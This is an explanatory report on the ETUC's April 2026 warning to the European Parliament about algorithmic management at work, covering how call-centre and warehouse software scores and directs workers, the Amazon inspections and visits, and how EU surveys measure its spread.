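# The ETUC's April 2026 warning to the European Parliament that workplace AI is "out of control"

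## What did the ETUC tell the European Parliament in April 2026?

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) represents Europe's trade unions in dealings with European Union (EU) institutions. On 15 April 2026 Giulio Romani, one of its leaders, told a meeting at the European Parliament in Brussels that the risks of artificial intelligence at work were already widespread and that software was setting the pace of work at the expense of workers' health. He said the EU needed binding law in response. The phrase "out of control" comes from the title of the ETUC's press release about the speech. The Estonian Trade Union Confederation (EAKL) republished the release in full as *Artificial Intelligence already out of control in workplaces, MEPs warned* (2026). MEPs are members of the European Parliament.

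### The ETUC and its place in EU law-making

The ETUC's members are national union confederations, such as EAKL, and European federations of unions in a single sector, rather than individual workers. In a letter to MEPs, *The EU needs a Dedicated Directive on Algorithmic Management* (2025), the ETUC says it represents 45 million workers. Joe Wilkins, a writer for the technology site Futurism, writes that its members come from 40 countries, so the membership extends well beyond the EU's 27 states.

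A general secretary heads the ETUC. Confederal secretaries are elected leaders who rank below that post, and each oversees a group of policy areas and speaks for the ETUC on them. Romani was therefore presenting the confederation's position, not a personal opinion. That position dated from 2022, when the ETUC first called for an EU directive on algorithmic systems at work. It repeated the call in a position paper, *Artificial Intelligence for Workers, Not Just for Profit*.

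The EU treaties require the European Commission to consult organisations of employers and workers, known as the "social partners", before it proposes laws on social policy. The ETUC represents workers in these consultations. Its main counterpart for employers is BusinessEurope, which represents national business federations. Both have a stake in the outcome and choose facts that support their position.

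Parliament could not itself grant Romani's request because, with narrow exceptions, only the Commission can propose an EU law. Parliament can ask for one under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, and the Commission must answer but may decline if it gives reasons. Parliament and the Council, which is made up of member states' ministers, then amend and adopt any proposal. Parliament had made such a request on 17 December 2025, in a resolution calling for EU rules on the use of software to manage workers. The Commission replied on 10 March 2026, five weeks before Romani spoke. Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* reported that the reply committed the Commission to little.

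### Managing workers and replacing them

The background paper for the April meeting, the European Parliament's *Human Work in the Digital Age* (2026), distinguishes between automating workers' tasks and automating their managers' functions. Public debate about AI and work mostly concerns the jobs that may disappear when tasks are automated. Romani's concern was the automation of management, which the paper calls algorithmic management. Such software may assign tasks, set shifts, measure performance or recommend discipline, though a human manager may still take the final decision. It need not use AI, so a program that divides each worker's parcels by hours worked and flags everyone below the average also counts.

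If a call centre installs a chatbot that answers customers by itself, it needs fewer staff, and the issue is replacement. If it keeps its staff and installs a program that scores their tone of voice during each call, they keep their jobs, but the work changes. A company can do both, and may buy both products from the same supplier, but they raise different legal questions. Romani's complaint was about the scoring program.

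The second term the meeting relied on was "psychosocial risks". The European Parliament paper defines them as "social and organisational aspects of the design and management of work" that could cause physical or psychological harm. Its examples include high work intensity, lack of autonomy, unsocial hours, harassment and job insecurity. The term refers to hazards, such as a target that leaves no time for a break, and not to the illnesses they may lead to, such as burnout. Fear of losing a job to a machine counts as job insecurity, but the definition does not cover the job loss itself.

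### The meeting of 15 April

Parliament's Committee on Employment and Social Affairs convened the meeting. Its chair, Li Andersson, invited the corresponding committees of the national parliaments, which made it an "interparliamentary committee meeting"; the ETUC called it a hearing in its release. Andersson wrote in the European Parliament's *Invitation to the Interparliamentary Committee Meeting* (2026) that the discussion would contribute to the committee's work on digitalisation and automation. The committee was waiting for the Commission to address that subject in the Quality Jobs Act, a proposal on working conditions due at the end of 2026.

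The draft agenda, which had the same title as the background paper, *Human Work in the Digital Age* (2026), divided the morning into two sessions after the opening remarks. The first covered the Platform Work Directive, a 2024 law that protects people who find work through digital platforms such as delivery apps, and what might follow it. The second covered digitalisation and psychosocial risks. Romani was listed as one of six speakers in the second session, which was scheduled to last 80 minutes, including a general exchange of views.

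The committee asked participants in advance, among other questions, whether current workplace health and safety rules were sufficient to address psychosocial risks. Romani's statement reads as a direct answer: "The current EU framework remains insufficient. Guidance alone is not enough."

### Romani's claims

According to the release that EAKL republished, Romani said that the risks linked with AI were already widespread rather than emerging, and were contributing to an escalating "stress epidemic" in Europe. As examples, he said that AI now monitors call centre workers' tone of voice and that warehouse software sets productivity targets workers can hardly meet, which puts them at risk. "Algorithmic systems determine work pace and track every movement," he said, adding that this leads to more stress and fatigue, and even to higher injury rates.

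Two examples can show that a practice exists, but not that it is widespread, and the release gives no figure for how many workers either practice affects. It also names no employer and cites no study on injuries. In EAKL's copy, the words "stress epidemic" link to another ETUC release, which attributes 10,000 deaths a year to stress at work. That figure covers workplace stress from all causes, so it cannot support a claim about software.

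Romani said psychosocial risks are "still too often treated as an individual issue rather than a ...". For example, if a warehouse worker loses sleep over missing a target, an employer who sees this as the worker's own problem will offer counselling or resilience training and leave the target unchanged. If the employer sees the target as the cause, they have to change it or the staffing, which no worker can do alone. Romani therefore called for legislation that places duties on employers, with mandatory risk assessments and stronger rights for workers to be informed and consulted. The release also includes a call for a separate "AI at work act", which would, among other things, let workers challenge and overturn automated decisions.

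Romani also acknowledged that digital tools offer "increased flexibility and improved productivity" and said that, with the right rules, they can improve working conditions. The ETUC wants to ban some practices, such as the processing of psychological data or of personal data unrelated to work, but the quoted remarks include no call for employers to give up algorithmic management altogether.

Romani emphasized health in April partly because the session was about psychosocial risks. The quoted remarks do not mention dismissals, but an ETUC statement issued in December 2025, after Parliament's vote, listed unfair and automated dismissals first, followed by invasive surveillance, opaque decisions and increased work intensity. IndustriAll Europe, the federation of unions in industry, also published that statement.

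### The headline and the speech

The words "out of control" appear once in the release, in the title. The opening sentence is almost as strong: MEPs "were told today" that bosses are abusing AI to carry out "Orwellian surveillance". The ETUC does not put that sentence in quotation marks or attribute it to Romani by name. It also paraphrases the call centre example and the claim that the risks are widespread. It directly quotes the sentence on work pace and the longer statement about the EU framework, both of which are more measured than the title.

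Romani's quoted remarks also cover more than the title, which is about artificial intelligence. Romani speaks of "digital technologies, including artificial intelligence and algorithmic management", and says "algorithmic systems" set the pace in warehouses. Ordinary software with no AI in it can calculate a picking target, so evidence about such software is relevant to Romani's argument but not necessarily to the title's claim about AI.

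The ETUC never defines "out of control". Judging by its demands, it means that neither the law nor the workforce has enough control over what employers do with AI. In writing about AI, the phrase often suggests a system that acts against its operators' wishes, but nothing in the release suggests this, and the employers it describes are getting what they want from the software.

Some of these distinctions were missing from press coverage. The Cypriot newspaper Politis, in *AI 'Already Out of Control' in Workplaces, ETUC Warns MEPs*, printed the "Orwellian surveillance" sentence as a quotation from Romani. It also reported him as saying that the use of AI at work had reached "crisis point", a phrase that is not in the release. The article said committee members were expected to include the ETUC's measures in the Quality Jobs Act, but they could not do so in April because the Commission had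 not yet proposed the act.

The agenda listed a live webcast, but the quotations in circulation come from the release. The ETUC selected them, and Romani may have said harsher or milder things in the room. *AI at work* (2026), by CEC European Managers, a European confederation of managers' associations, supports the general direction of the speech. It records that the ETUC concentrated on protecting workers from algorithmic management and on extending the safeguards for platform workers to the rest of the labour market, but it does not include the terms "out of control" or "Orwellian".

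### Other speakers

Marinos Moushouttas, the labour minister of Cyprus, opened the meeting with Andersson and a Commission official, because Cyprus then held the presidency of the Council. CBN's *Minister Moushouttas stresses the need for a fair transition* reports that he cited a study by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, in which full automation threatens only about 2.3% of jobs but the content of many more will change. Moushouttas agreed with Romani that mental strain, loss of control and worries about privacy are increasingly documented. The remedies CBN mentions are training, transparent algorithms, attention to workload and proper implementation of the Platform Work Directive, but not a further EU law.

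Manuela Geleng, the Commission's director for jobs and skills, said 29% of workers in the EU report stress, depression or anxiety caused or made worse by work. This figure also covers work in general. EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety and health at work, presented its latest data on digital technologies and psychosocial risks. Its director, William Cockburn, was scheduled to give the keynote in Romani's session.

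The ILO's Nuno Meira Simões da Cunha was more cautious than Romani. He described software that already allocates tasks, monitors performance and structures working time, and he warned that automated recruitment can reproduce old inequalities present in its data. But in the ILO's view, the overall effect of AI on employment and working conditions was still uncertain and would depend on how governments and the social partners handle it. This is compatible with Romani's position, because a risk can be common even when the overall balance of harm and benefit is uncertain.

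Three MEPs were listed for the first session. Marc Angel, who chairs the group that monitors the Platform Work Directive, argued that transparency is worth little if nobody can trace how an automated decision was made. Andrzej Buła had already backed a request for EU rules as rapporteur, the member who drafts Parliament's text, for the December resolution. Michael McNamara, whose attendance was unconfirmed in the draft agenda, was co-rapporteur on the Digital Omnibus on AI, a proposal to amend the EU's AI Act. The account by CEC European Managers includes no remarks from Buła or McNamara, but it does include some from national parliaments. Pascale Gruny of the French Senate doubted that member states would write the Platform Work Directive into national law by the deadline of 6 December 2026. The account also includes a Czech argument that companies should not be able to treat algorithms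 as trade secrets.

The agenda listed Isaline Ossieur, a senior adviser at the employers' group BusinessEurope, directly after Romani. BusinessEurope argued that the 2024 legislation already provides a basis for action and that member states need room to adapt rules to their own circumstances. It cited Belgium as a warning because the country has extensive regulation and some of the highest burnout levels in the EU. The example is weaker than it looks because Belgium may regulate heavily in response to high burnout, and the comparison doesn't show how much burnout the country would have without its rules.

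The same argument continued that day in the employment committee, which took up a draft report by Estelle Ceulemans, a Belgian Socialist who was also on the list for Romani's session. The report calls on the Commission to propose a directive on psychosocial risks and would oblige employers to assess those risks before introducing surveillance or digital management technologies, according to Agence Europe's *Estelle Ceulemans calls for mandatory assessment of psychosocial risks in workplace*. Most political groups supported the broad outline, according to Agence Europe's *Psychosocial risks at work*. The conservative ECR group saw no need for a new directive, and members of the hard-right Patriots for Europe objected to the burden on companies. BusinessEurope wrote to the committee's members urging them to reject the report's legislative annex, according to Agence Europe's *BusinessEurope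 calls on European Parliament to reject legislation on stress at work*.

CEC European Managers was not on the agenda as a speaker, but it stated its own position in its account of the meeting. It wrote that many organisations have not clearly defined who is responsible for an AI system, and that senior management, human resources, the IT department and an outside supplier may each have had a part in it. It said the managers who apply the results every day remain accountable for them and have to explain to their teams how the system works, even though they may not have chosen it or fully understand it.

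## How does software monitor and direct people at work?

Romani's two examples, the call centre and the warehouse, follow the same sequence. Software records what a worker does, converts the record into a number and compares that number with a target or with colleagues' numbers. A manager then acts on the comparison, or the software triggers a consequence automatically. The employer or its supplier decides, for example, how much an apology counts for in a call or how many items an hour are enough, and workers often do not know what was decided.

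### From a phone call to a score

Call centres measured their staff closely long before they had AI. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, recall that in the late 1990s programs already routed the calls, dictated the pace of work and recorded conversations. Supervisors then listened to a sample of the recordings and judged how well each agent had done. Newer products rate every call automatically. A typical one works like this:

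1. The phone system records the call and stores it with the agent's name, the length of the call and any time the customer spent on hold.
2. A speech recognition program converts the recording into text and marks who said what.
3. Another program rates the text. It may label each sentence positive, negative or neutral, a technique called sentiment analysis, and check whether the agent used required phrases, such as a question to confirm the customer's identity.
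4. A formula combines the ratings, often with the length of the call, into one score. The scores for all of an agent's calls go into a weekly or monthly average.
5. Managers see the average on a screen, along with the lowest-rated calls, and use it for coaching, bonuses or discipline.

Transcription and sentiment analysis use AI models trained on large numbers of recordings and texts, but storing a file and calculating a weighted average do not involve AI.

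A call's sentiment score depends heavily on the formula. In an invented case, a customer rings for the third time about a broken internet connection and calls the company useless, but is calm by the end because the agent has arranged a repair. If the formula averages sentiment over the whole conversation, the call counts against the agent. If it compares the last minute with the first, the same call may score well. An agent on a complaints line could do excellent work and still get low scores from whole-call averaging, and the scores alone would not show why.

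Employers have a reasonable case for scoring every call. According to Pannini and Benassi, the stated aim was a more consistent and objective assessment, and the additional data also makes it easier to spot recurring problems and training needs. If a supervisor reviews only four of an agent's 800 monthly calls, those four may happen to be worse than usual. Scoring all 800 removes that risk, but it doesn't remove errors that recur in every call, which could happen if the program regularly misreads an agent's accent.

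### Sentiment in a transcript and emotion in a voice

The ETUC's example was about tone of voice, but a program that rates a transcript does not measure tone because it has only the words. If an agent says "I'll look into that for you" wearily one day and brightly the next, the transcript and the rating will be the same.

A program that infers emotion from the voice uses features of the sound, such as pitch, loudness, speed, pauses and how often the two speakers talk over each other. Its developers train a model on recordings that people have labelled, for example as "angry" or "calm", and the model applies the patterns it finds to new calls. Such a program might rate the Monday and Tuesday calls differently without recognising a single word. Some products combine both methods.

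Neither method measures what the agent feels. A head cold or a naturally flat voice affects how an agent sounds, and an agent reading from a script may use cheerful words in any mood. The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work covers inferences from biometric data such as the voice, but not from text alone. Agents may struggle to find out which method their employer uses, because both can produce the same coloured label on a manager's screen.

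Employers can analyse speech outside call centres too. In OnLabor's *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026), the Swedish union lawyer Sonia Bastigkeit Ericstam lists the tone and words of someone serving a hamburger among the data that software may use to manage people.

### Evidence from British call centres

Pannini and Benassi studied how call scoring works in practice in Britain, which is outside the EU and has no law specific to AI. In November 2025 they surveyed more than 700 workers in several call centres, and they also interviewed union representatives from eight call centres. They found that 81.3% of agents in telecoms and finance had their voices recorded constantly.

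The 81.3% figure is for agents whose calls are recorded. Pannini and Benassi write that recording "typically includes sentiment analysis", so software probably scores the calls of a large share of agents, though somewhat less than 81.3%.

Some workers reported drops in their scores that nobody could explain. Managers and the outside firms that develop the software usually assure staff that it analyses only the technical content of a conversation. Many of the union representatives suspected that it also rates tone, and many thought it might be sensitive to accents or put neurodiverse employees at a disadvantage.

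The worry about accents could be justified even if the managers are right. If an agent says "I can do that today" and the program transcribes it as "I can't do that today", the sentiment rating will be based on the wrong text, and the agent will lose points for a refusal that never happened. The interviews show that representatives fear such errors, but measuring how common they are would require comparing recordings with transcripts for agents with different accents.

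Union representatives told Pannini and Benassi that sentiment-related scores can change the variable part of an agent's pay by up to 40%. For a hypothetical agent with a basic wage of £2,000 a month and a possible bonus of £300, that would be up to £120, or about 5% of total pay. That is a lot to lose for reasons no one can explain. However, the 40% figure comes from interviews with one side, not from pay records, and it is a maximum, so most agents may have less at stake.

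In some of the call centres, an agent can ask a manager to review a call with a negative score, but in others a review is hard to get. Pannini and Benassi found that workers seemed to feel less negative about the software where they could challenge a score more easily and a manager could correct it. They studied how fair the process seemed to workers and did not test whether the corrected scores were more accurate. Workplaces that allow reviews may also treat their staff better in other ways, which could explain the difference in feelings.

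Many managers had only a limited understanding of how the algorithms worked. They can still review a score without knowing anything about the model, by listening to the call and judging how well the agent handled it, but they need enough time to listen and the authority to change the score.

Workers and their representatives also wanted a say in whether and how employers use such tools, but employers often consulted them only after deciding to adopt the software. Workers seldom investigate the technology themselves. In 2024, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) surveyed its telecoms and financial services members in Britain. According to the CWU's *T&FS* page on artificial intelligence, 95% had not tried to find out how a particular technology worked, and 79.3% were unaware of new technology at work and of their ability to challenge it.

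An Italian case shows that unions can negotiate earlier. In March 2025 the call centre company Konecta Italia signed a company-level agreement on AI, which Partnership on AI's *How an Italian trade union won AI protections for call center workers* describes as the country's first. Italian law requires negotiation over new technology tools, which gave the union, SLC-CGIL, leverage that British representatives often lack.

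### From a barcode scan to a letter

Warehouse workers generate the data with a scanner. The device identifies the worker, gives instructions about which item to store or fetch, and reads the item's barcode when the worker has done so. Warehouses need these scans to track their stock, but each scan also records the time, so the scans show how fast the person is working.

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has published a detailed description of one such system, used in Amazon's French warehouses, which it began inspecting in 2019. According to the CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024), Amazon stored the data from every scan and used it to calculate indicators of each employee's quality, productivity and inactivity. Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, a legal analysis of the CNIL's decision, adds that supervisors could see a worker's latest error,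 the time of each scan and the number of items scanned in the last hour.

Three of the indicators measured gaps between scans:

- "Stow Machine Gun" signalled an error if a worker storing items scanned one less than 1.25 seconds after the last.
- "Idle time" signalled that a scanner had been inactive for ten minutes or more.
- "Latency under ten minutes" signalled interruptions of between one and ten minutes. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that it applied just before and after scheduled breaks.

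The indicator used the 1.25 seconds to flag suspiciously fast work, not as a speed target. A worker who scans two items almost at once has probably not put the first one away properly.

Scanner data can show that a worker stopped scanning, but not why. Amazon told the CNIL that idle time usually had one of three causes: a technical fault, a worker who needed help with the task, or an excessive unauthorised break. All three produce the same record of ten minutes without a scan, which appeared as a blue bar on the supervisor's screen. To find out the cause, the supervisor has to ask the worker to account for the time. Work away from the scanner, such as training a new colleague, is also harder to track.

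During a shift, Amazon supervisors could use the results to offer a slow worker coaching or move them to another task. Each week, managers used the results to appraise employees and to plan training and teams. According to Wolters Kluwer, the company sent a worker an "awareness letter" to discuss retraining if they had too much idle time or if their performance fell by more than 10% from one week to the next. Disciplinary sanctions sometimes followed these letters.

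The inspections are now seven years old, and the system has probably changed. During the proceedings Amazon said it would stop using the 1.25-second indicator, raise the idle-time threshold to 30 minutes and keep data for seven days instead of 31. A French court has since found all three indicators lawful, though not the 31 days of storage. An Amazon spokesperson defended the system in Insurance Journal's *French Regulator Fines Amazon for ‘Intrusive’ Staff Surveillance* (2024), saying that warehouse management systems are "industry standard" and necessary for safety, quality and efficiency. The CNIL accepted that Amazon's business could justify having a scanner system, but objected to how much detail the company recorded about individuals and how long it kept the data.

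### How a target can keep rising

Managers need something to compare a worker's hourly output with. An employer can time the task and set a fixed target that a person could sustain for a whole shift. It can also base the target on the team's recent output, so that the target rises when the team works faster.

Suppose eight people pick items at rates of 80, 84, 88, 92, 96, 100, 104 and 108 an hour. The employer sets each month's target at the rate that the fastest quarter of the team reached the month before. The fastest two people both picked at least 104 items an hour, so the second month's target is 104. Everyone then works 5% faster each month to try to reach the target. The table follows the person who started at 100, with figures rounded to whole items.

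| Month | Target per hour | This worker's rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None yet | 100 | – |
| 2 | 104 | 105 | Met |
| 3 | 109 | 110 | Met |
| 4 | 115 | 116 | Met |
| 5 | 120 | 116 (no further increase) | Missed |

By the fifth month, this worker is 16% faster than at the start but still misses the target, because the rest of the team also sped up in month 4. A target of 120 items an hour allows 30 seconds per item, compared with the 36 seconds the worker took in month 1. Nobody had to decide that 30 seconds was reasonable or check whether a person could keep up that pace for eight hours.

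This target stops rising if the fastest quarter stops getting faster, but a target based on the team's average can still rise. The average of the eight starting rates is 94. If the four people below it speed up to 94 and nobody else changes pace, the average becomes 98, which puts five people below target. If they catch up too, the average rises to just over 100. It can keep rising until everyone works at the pace of the fastest person, 108.

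Li Andersson, the chair of Parliament's employment committee, believes that Amazon's targets work like this. In *Europe vs. Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk* (2026), she writes that the company calculates them from averages, and she calls the result a "doom loop". Amazon has not published the formula, and Andersson acknowledges that MEPs did not get a clear picture of how the company uses its data. The example shows that such a loop is possible with nothing more advanced than a spreadsheet, but not that Amazon uses one.

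### What MEPs found at Amazon

Parliament and Amazon had been in dispute for years over the company's absence from hearings on its warehouses. Amazon sent its chief legal officer, David Zapolsky, and two vice presidents to one on 28 January 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Hearing on working conditions in Amazon warehouses* (2026). In their opening remarks, they said that robots now bring items to workers at many sites, which reduces lifting and carrying, and that many of Amazon's technologies are "industry standard or industry leading". They did not say in those remarks whether the company measures individual workers.

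At the end of October 2026, Andersson led seven committee members on visits to three Amazon warehouses, in Mönchengladbach and Dortmund in Germany and near Katowice in Poland. Andersson presented the delegation's report on 19 November at a symposium that the union federation UNI Europa co-hosted. The Brussels Times' *Amazon warehouse visit highlights need for EU workplace AI rules, says MEP* (2026) summarised it five days later. The delegation found that management described working conditions very differently from workers and union leaders, who raised concerns about surveillance, algorithmic management and rising productivity targets. "The faster you perform, the higher the performance target will develop," Andersson told the newspaper.

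The report's account of rising targets comes from testimony. The MEPs say they directly observed demanding physical work and a faster pace linked to automation. This is compatible with Amazon's point about robots. A worker who no longer walks between shelves carries less, but also loses the break from picking that the walk provided, and the next item may arrive as soon as the last one is done.

In Walsroder Zeitung's *Arbeiten gegen den Countdown* (2026), Kim van Sparrentak, a Green MEP, described a screen that counted down the seconds after a worker scanned an item. At the most automated site, she said, workers could also play a game to see who was fastest. A countdown directs people as well as measuring them, because they can see during each task whether they are falling behind.

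*Wie überwacht Amazon seine Beschäftigten?* (Andersson and Anttila, 2026) reports that Amazon's managers called the allegations a misunderstanding. They said that Amazon measured work processes, never individual employees, and that it was naturally a supervisor's job to help anyone who fell behind. When the MEPs asked in Dortmund what happened to people who missed performance targets, they were told there were only neutral feedback talks.

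This denial is hard to reconcile with the French findings, which describe indicators for each employee and weekly individual appraisals. Practice may differ in Germany and Poland, or have changed since 2019. The managers may also have meant that the data is collected to run the warehouse, not to watch people. But a supervisor has to identify a worker who has fallen behind before helping them, and scanner data is the obvious way to do that in a building with hundreds of people. Amazon could settle the question by showing what supervisors see on their screens.

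The consequences of missing targets seem to vary by country. Adrian Zempel, who chairs the works council at the Dortmund warehouse, said that workers in countries such as the United States, Canada and Poland receive partly automated warnings, which German labour law does not allow. Zempel added that workers in Dortmund experience even the feedback talks as a serious consequence.

All of these accounts come from interested parties. Andersson sits with the Left group and wants an EU law on algorithmic management, the works council represents employees, and Amazon has a reputation to defend. In its reply to the Brussels Times, the company asked policymakers to "consider the full picture" and said it employs hundreds of thousands of people in the EU, offers modern and safe workplaces and deals constructively with works councils every day. In the parts of the reply that the newspaper quoted, Amazon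 does not explain how it sets its targets.

### Offices and work schedules

Office software can follow the same sequence as a scanner. A program on a work computer may log when someone signs in, which applications are open and how often the person types or moves the mouse. Some programs also take screenshots. The software adds this up as "active time". An accountant who spends an hour reading a contract on paper will appear inactive, just as a warehouse worker with a broken scanner does. These measures suit data entry better than work that is mostly reading, thinking or talking to people.

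Scheduling software can direct people without monitoring them. A shop's program might use past sales to forecast the number of customers for each hour of the coming week, work out how many staff the shop needs, and fill the shifts within the limits set by contracts and rest periods. If it forecasts a quiet Tuesday afternoon, someone may get a shorter shift. The program can do this without any record of how well that person works. But an employer could also have it use performance scores, for example by giving the busiest and best-paid hours to the people with the highest sales. The scores would then help determine people's hours and income.

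### Which steps use AI

The table shows the kind of software each step usually involves. Products differ, and a supplier may advertise a fixed rule as AI.

| Step | Usual technique |
|---|---|
| Recording and storing calls | Ordinary software |
| Converting speech to text | AI |
| Rating the sentiment of a transcript | Usually AI; older products count positive and negative words |
| Inferring emotion from the voice | AI |
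| Combining ratings into a score | Ordinary software |
| Logging scans, hourly rates and idle time | Ordinary software |
| Setting a target from recent rates | Ordinary software |
| Logging typing and open applications | Ordinary software |
| Forecasting customers or orders | Often AI, sometimes simple averages |
| Filling shifts | Usually ordinary software that searches for the best fit |

AI is central to Romani's call centre example but may not be used in the warehouse at all, so a law that covered only AI might not apply to a warehouse target.

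The technique also affects how well an employer can explain a result. Bastigkeit Ericstam writes that with AI it is difficult to understand why a certain input leads to a certain output. A picker with a list of their scans and the formula for the target could check the result with a calculator, but a call-centre agent with the full transcript of a call might still be unable to work out why it scored 62 and not 75.

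The warehouse workers whom the MEPs met did not know how their targets were set. Andersson said in 24Kurier's *Europejska Komisja Zatrudnienia i Spraw Socjalnych* (2026), a sponsored article about the Polish visit, that workers had not been told what data Amazon collects or how it uses the data to rate them. Andrzej Buła, rapporteur for Parliament's December 2025 resolution, said in the same article that employers should explain things like how long a worker has to scan one product. This is easy to explain if a simple formula sets the time.

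## How many workers in the EU are managed by software?

About one in six workers in the EU reports that a computer program monitors their performance. The share rises to about four in ten if it also includes workers who get their tasks or working hours from a program, and those who report only a small amount of such monitoring or direction. Estimates of the share of companies using such software vary far more, from 14.5% to 79%. Romani's claim that the risks are already widespread is fair in the sense that tens of millions of people work under such software, but the surveys do not support it if "widespread" means most workers. The surveys also cover software with or without AI, and they do not measure how many workers are harmed.

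### What workers reported

The main source on workers is the *European Working Conditions Survey 2024* by Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on living and working conditions. Its interviewers spoke face to face with 36,644 people in 35 countries, including all 27 EU members. Eurofound chose the participants at random so that the results would represent the whole workforce.

In the EU, 17% of workers interviewed said that, to a large or some extent, a computer program monitors their work performance, 16% that it allocates their tasks and 10% that it determines when they have to work. Eurofound's *A new world of work*, a summary of the first findings, calls these practices "not that widespread", but 17% of the EU's roughly 200 million workers is about 34 million people.

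Parliament used higher figures from the same survey in its December resolution. The European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) states that software monitors the performance of 26.5% of workers and allocates tasks to 27.4%. The most likely reason for the difference is that Parliament also counted people who answered "to a small extent". If so, more than a third of the workers it counted as monitored gave that answer.

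Two other figures from this survey are also cited. *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (De Micheli, Dente and colleagues, 2025), a study for Parliament's research service, gives 42.3% as the share of workers for whom a program performs at least one of the three functions. The European Parliament background paper for Romani's meeting says 26% of workers are under "some form of algorithmic management". That is almost the same as the 26.5% for monitoring alone, but this seems to be a coincidence, because Eurofound describes the 26% as workers who have some elements of their work decided by a program.

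Eurofound also asked whether there was a clear procedure for raising a problem with an automated decision. About  15% of all workers said yes, a little over half of the 26% who have a program deciding part of their work. The other 11% or so know of no clear way to object, though some may have a procedure that nobody has told them about.

In late October 2026, Eurofound published a closer analysis, *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), which left out the self-employed. Among employees, 19% reported monitoring, 18% task allocation and 10% scheduling.

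The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger survey, AIM-WORK, and the Commission published the results in *Survey results show that one in three EU workers use AI tools* (2025). The survey covered more than 70,000 workers in all member states in 2024 and 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI*. Employers digitally tracked the hours of 37% of workers and the entry and exit of 36%, and about a quarter worked under some form of algorithmic management.

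Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace* reports that 24% of workers in AIM-WORK have their working time "allocated automatically via digital devices", more than twice Eurofound's figure of 10%. Different wording may explain much of the gap. If a ward manager writes the rota and a nurse receives it through an app, the nurse might say that a device allocates the shifts, but might not say that a program determines them.

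The highest figure from workers is 51.3%, from Special Eurobarometer 554, a Commission opinion poll of about 26,000 people in April and May 2024. De Micheli and colleagues explain that pollsters asked people in work whether their current or most recent workplace used digital tools for any of six purposes, including hiring and safety. Someone could answer yes because the personnel department uses software to sort job applications, even if no software affects their own working day.

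### What employers reported

Between June and August 2024, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) surveyed mid-level managers at 6,047 companies with at least 20 employees in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan and the United States. It asked about 15 ways of using software to "partially or fully automate" managers' tasks, and published the results in 2025. In the four EU countries, 79% of companies used software in at least one of these ways, compared with 90% in the United States and 40% in Japan.

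A hotel that does nothing more than plan its shifts with a program would be among the 79%. Most of the European companies used three to five of the tools, and De Micheli and colleagues list how common some of them were:

| Use of software | Share of companies in the four EU countries |
|---|---|
| Giving instructions, including schedules and tasks (at least one tool) | 69% |
| Tracking working time | 44% |
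| Tracking whether work is complete | 40% |
| Evaluating workers, including setting targets (at least one tool) | 35% |
| Monitoring the speed of work | 15% |
| Monitoring health and safety | 15% |
| Tracking location | 12% |
| Monitoring the content and tone of conversations or emails | 6% |
| Monitoring fatigue or alertness | 5% |

Romani's two examples are among the less common uses. 6% of companies monitored the content and tone of conversations or emails, and 15% monitored the speed of work. But few companies run a call centre or a large warehouse, so such monitoring could still be common in the workplaces Romani was talking about.

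According to the European Parliament resolution, 60% of the managers surveyed believed that algorithmic management improved the quality of their decisions. Nearly two thirds had concerns about the tools they used. 28% said it was unclear who was accountable when a decision turned out to be wrong, 27% could not follow the logic of a decision or recommendation, and 27% thought the tools did not adequately protect workers' physical and mental health. These shares appear to include the American and Japanese managers.

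The 60% figure is based on opinion, and people are not the best judges of their own decisions. The worry about health deserves more weight because it comes from managers who use the software and have no obvious reason to exaggerate its dangers. Cost was the most common reason companies gave for using none of the tools, followed in Europe and Japan by resistance from staff.

A survey of employers by the safety agency EU-OSHA in the same year produced a much lower figure. De Micheli and colleagues calculate from its answers that 14.5% of EU companies use algorithmic management. Between May and October 2024, EU-OSHA interviewed the person who knew most about managing health and safety at each of 41,458 workplaces with five or more employees in the EU and three neighbouring countries. It asked whether the workplace used "machines, systems or computers" to monitor performance, or to allocate tasks,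 working time or shifts automatically.

In Germany, the result was 16.5% in the EU-OSHA survey and 78% in the OECD's. The surveys were only a few months apart, too little time for German companies to have changed that much. The OECD left out companies with fewer than 20 employees, spoke to different people and asked about a much longer list of tools. De Micheli and colleagues think this broader question is the main reason for the gap.

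The Commission's 2025 study of algorithmic management falls between the two. A footnote to the resolution quotes the study's conclusion that "it can be argued that over one-quarter of companies" in the EU use algorithmic management. The wording suggests an estimate based on incomplete evidence rather than a count.

Two of these results appear together in a Euronews article, *1 in 4 European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI* (Desmarais, 2025). The article reports the one in four figure directly above a picture caption that gives the share of companies using an automated management tool as eight out of ten.

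### Why the estimates differ so much

Suppose a town has ten companies. Nine have 20 employees each and the tenth has 820, which makes 1,000 workers. The large company runs a call centre, where AI scores the calls of 400 agents. Seven of the small companies plan their shifts with a simple program without AI. The other two use no software to manage their workers.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| What share of companies uses software to monitor performance? | 10% |
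| What share of companies uses AI to manage workers? | 10% |
| What share of companies uses any software to manage workers? | 80% |
| What share of workers has software monitoring their performance? | 40% |
| What share of workers is employed by a company that monitors performance with software? | 82% |

All five answers are correct. If half of the agents do not know that a program scores their calls, 20% of workers would say in a survey that their performance is monitored, while a survey of managers would still show monitoring at 10% of companies. Such gaps in knowledge are likely. According to the resolution, most employers and managers say they told staff about the digital tools in use, but fewer than half of workers say they were told, and only 18% say they received a detailed explanation.

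Parliament wrote in the resolution that "between one-quarter and 80 %" of companies in the EU use at least one form of algorithmic management. The lower end matches the Commission's study and the upper end matches the OECD survey. Parliament acknowledged that estimates vary, but it did not mention that the 80% comes from four countries and excludes small companies. It also left out EU-OSHA's 14.5% figure, which would have lowered the bottom of the range, although its own research service had published that figure two months earlier.

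The surveys of workers are more useful for Romani's argument than the surveys of companies, because the complaint is about what happens to people. A company survey counts a company that monitors three of its 5,000 employees the same as one that monitors all of them.

### Small and mid-sized companies in 2026

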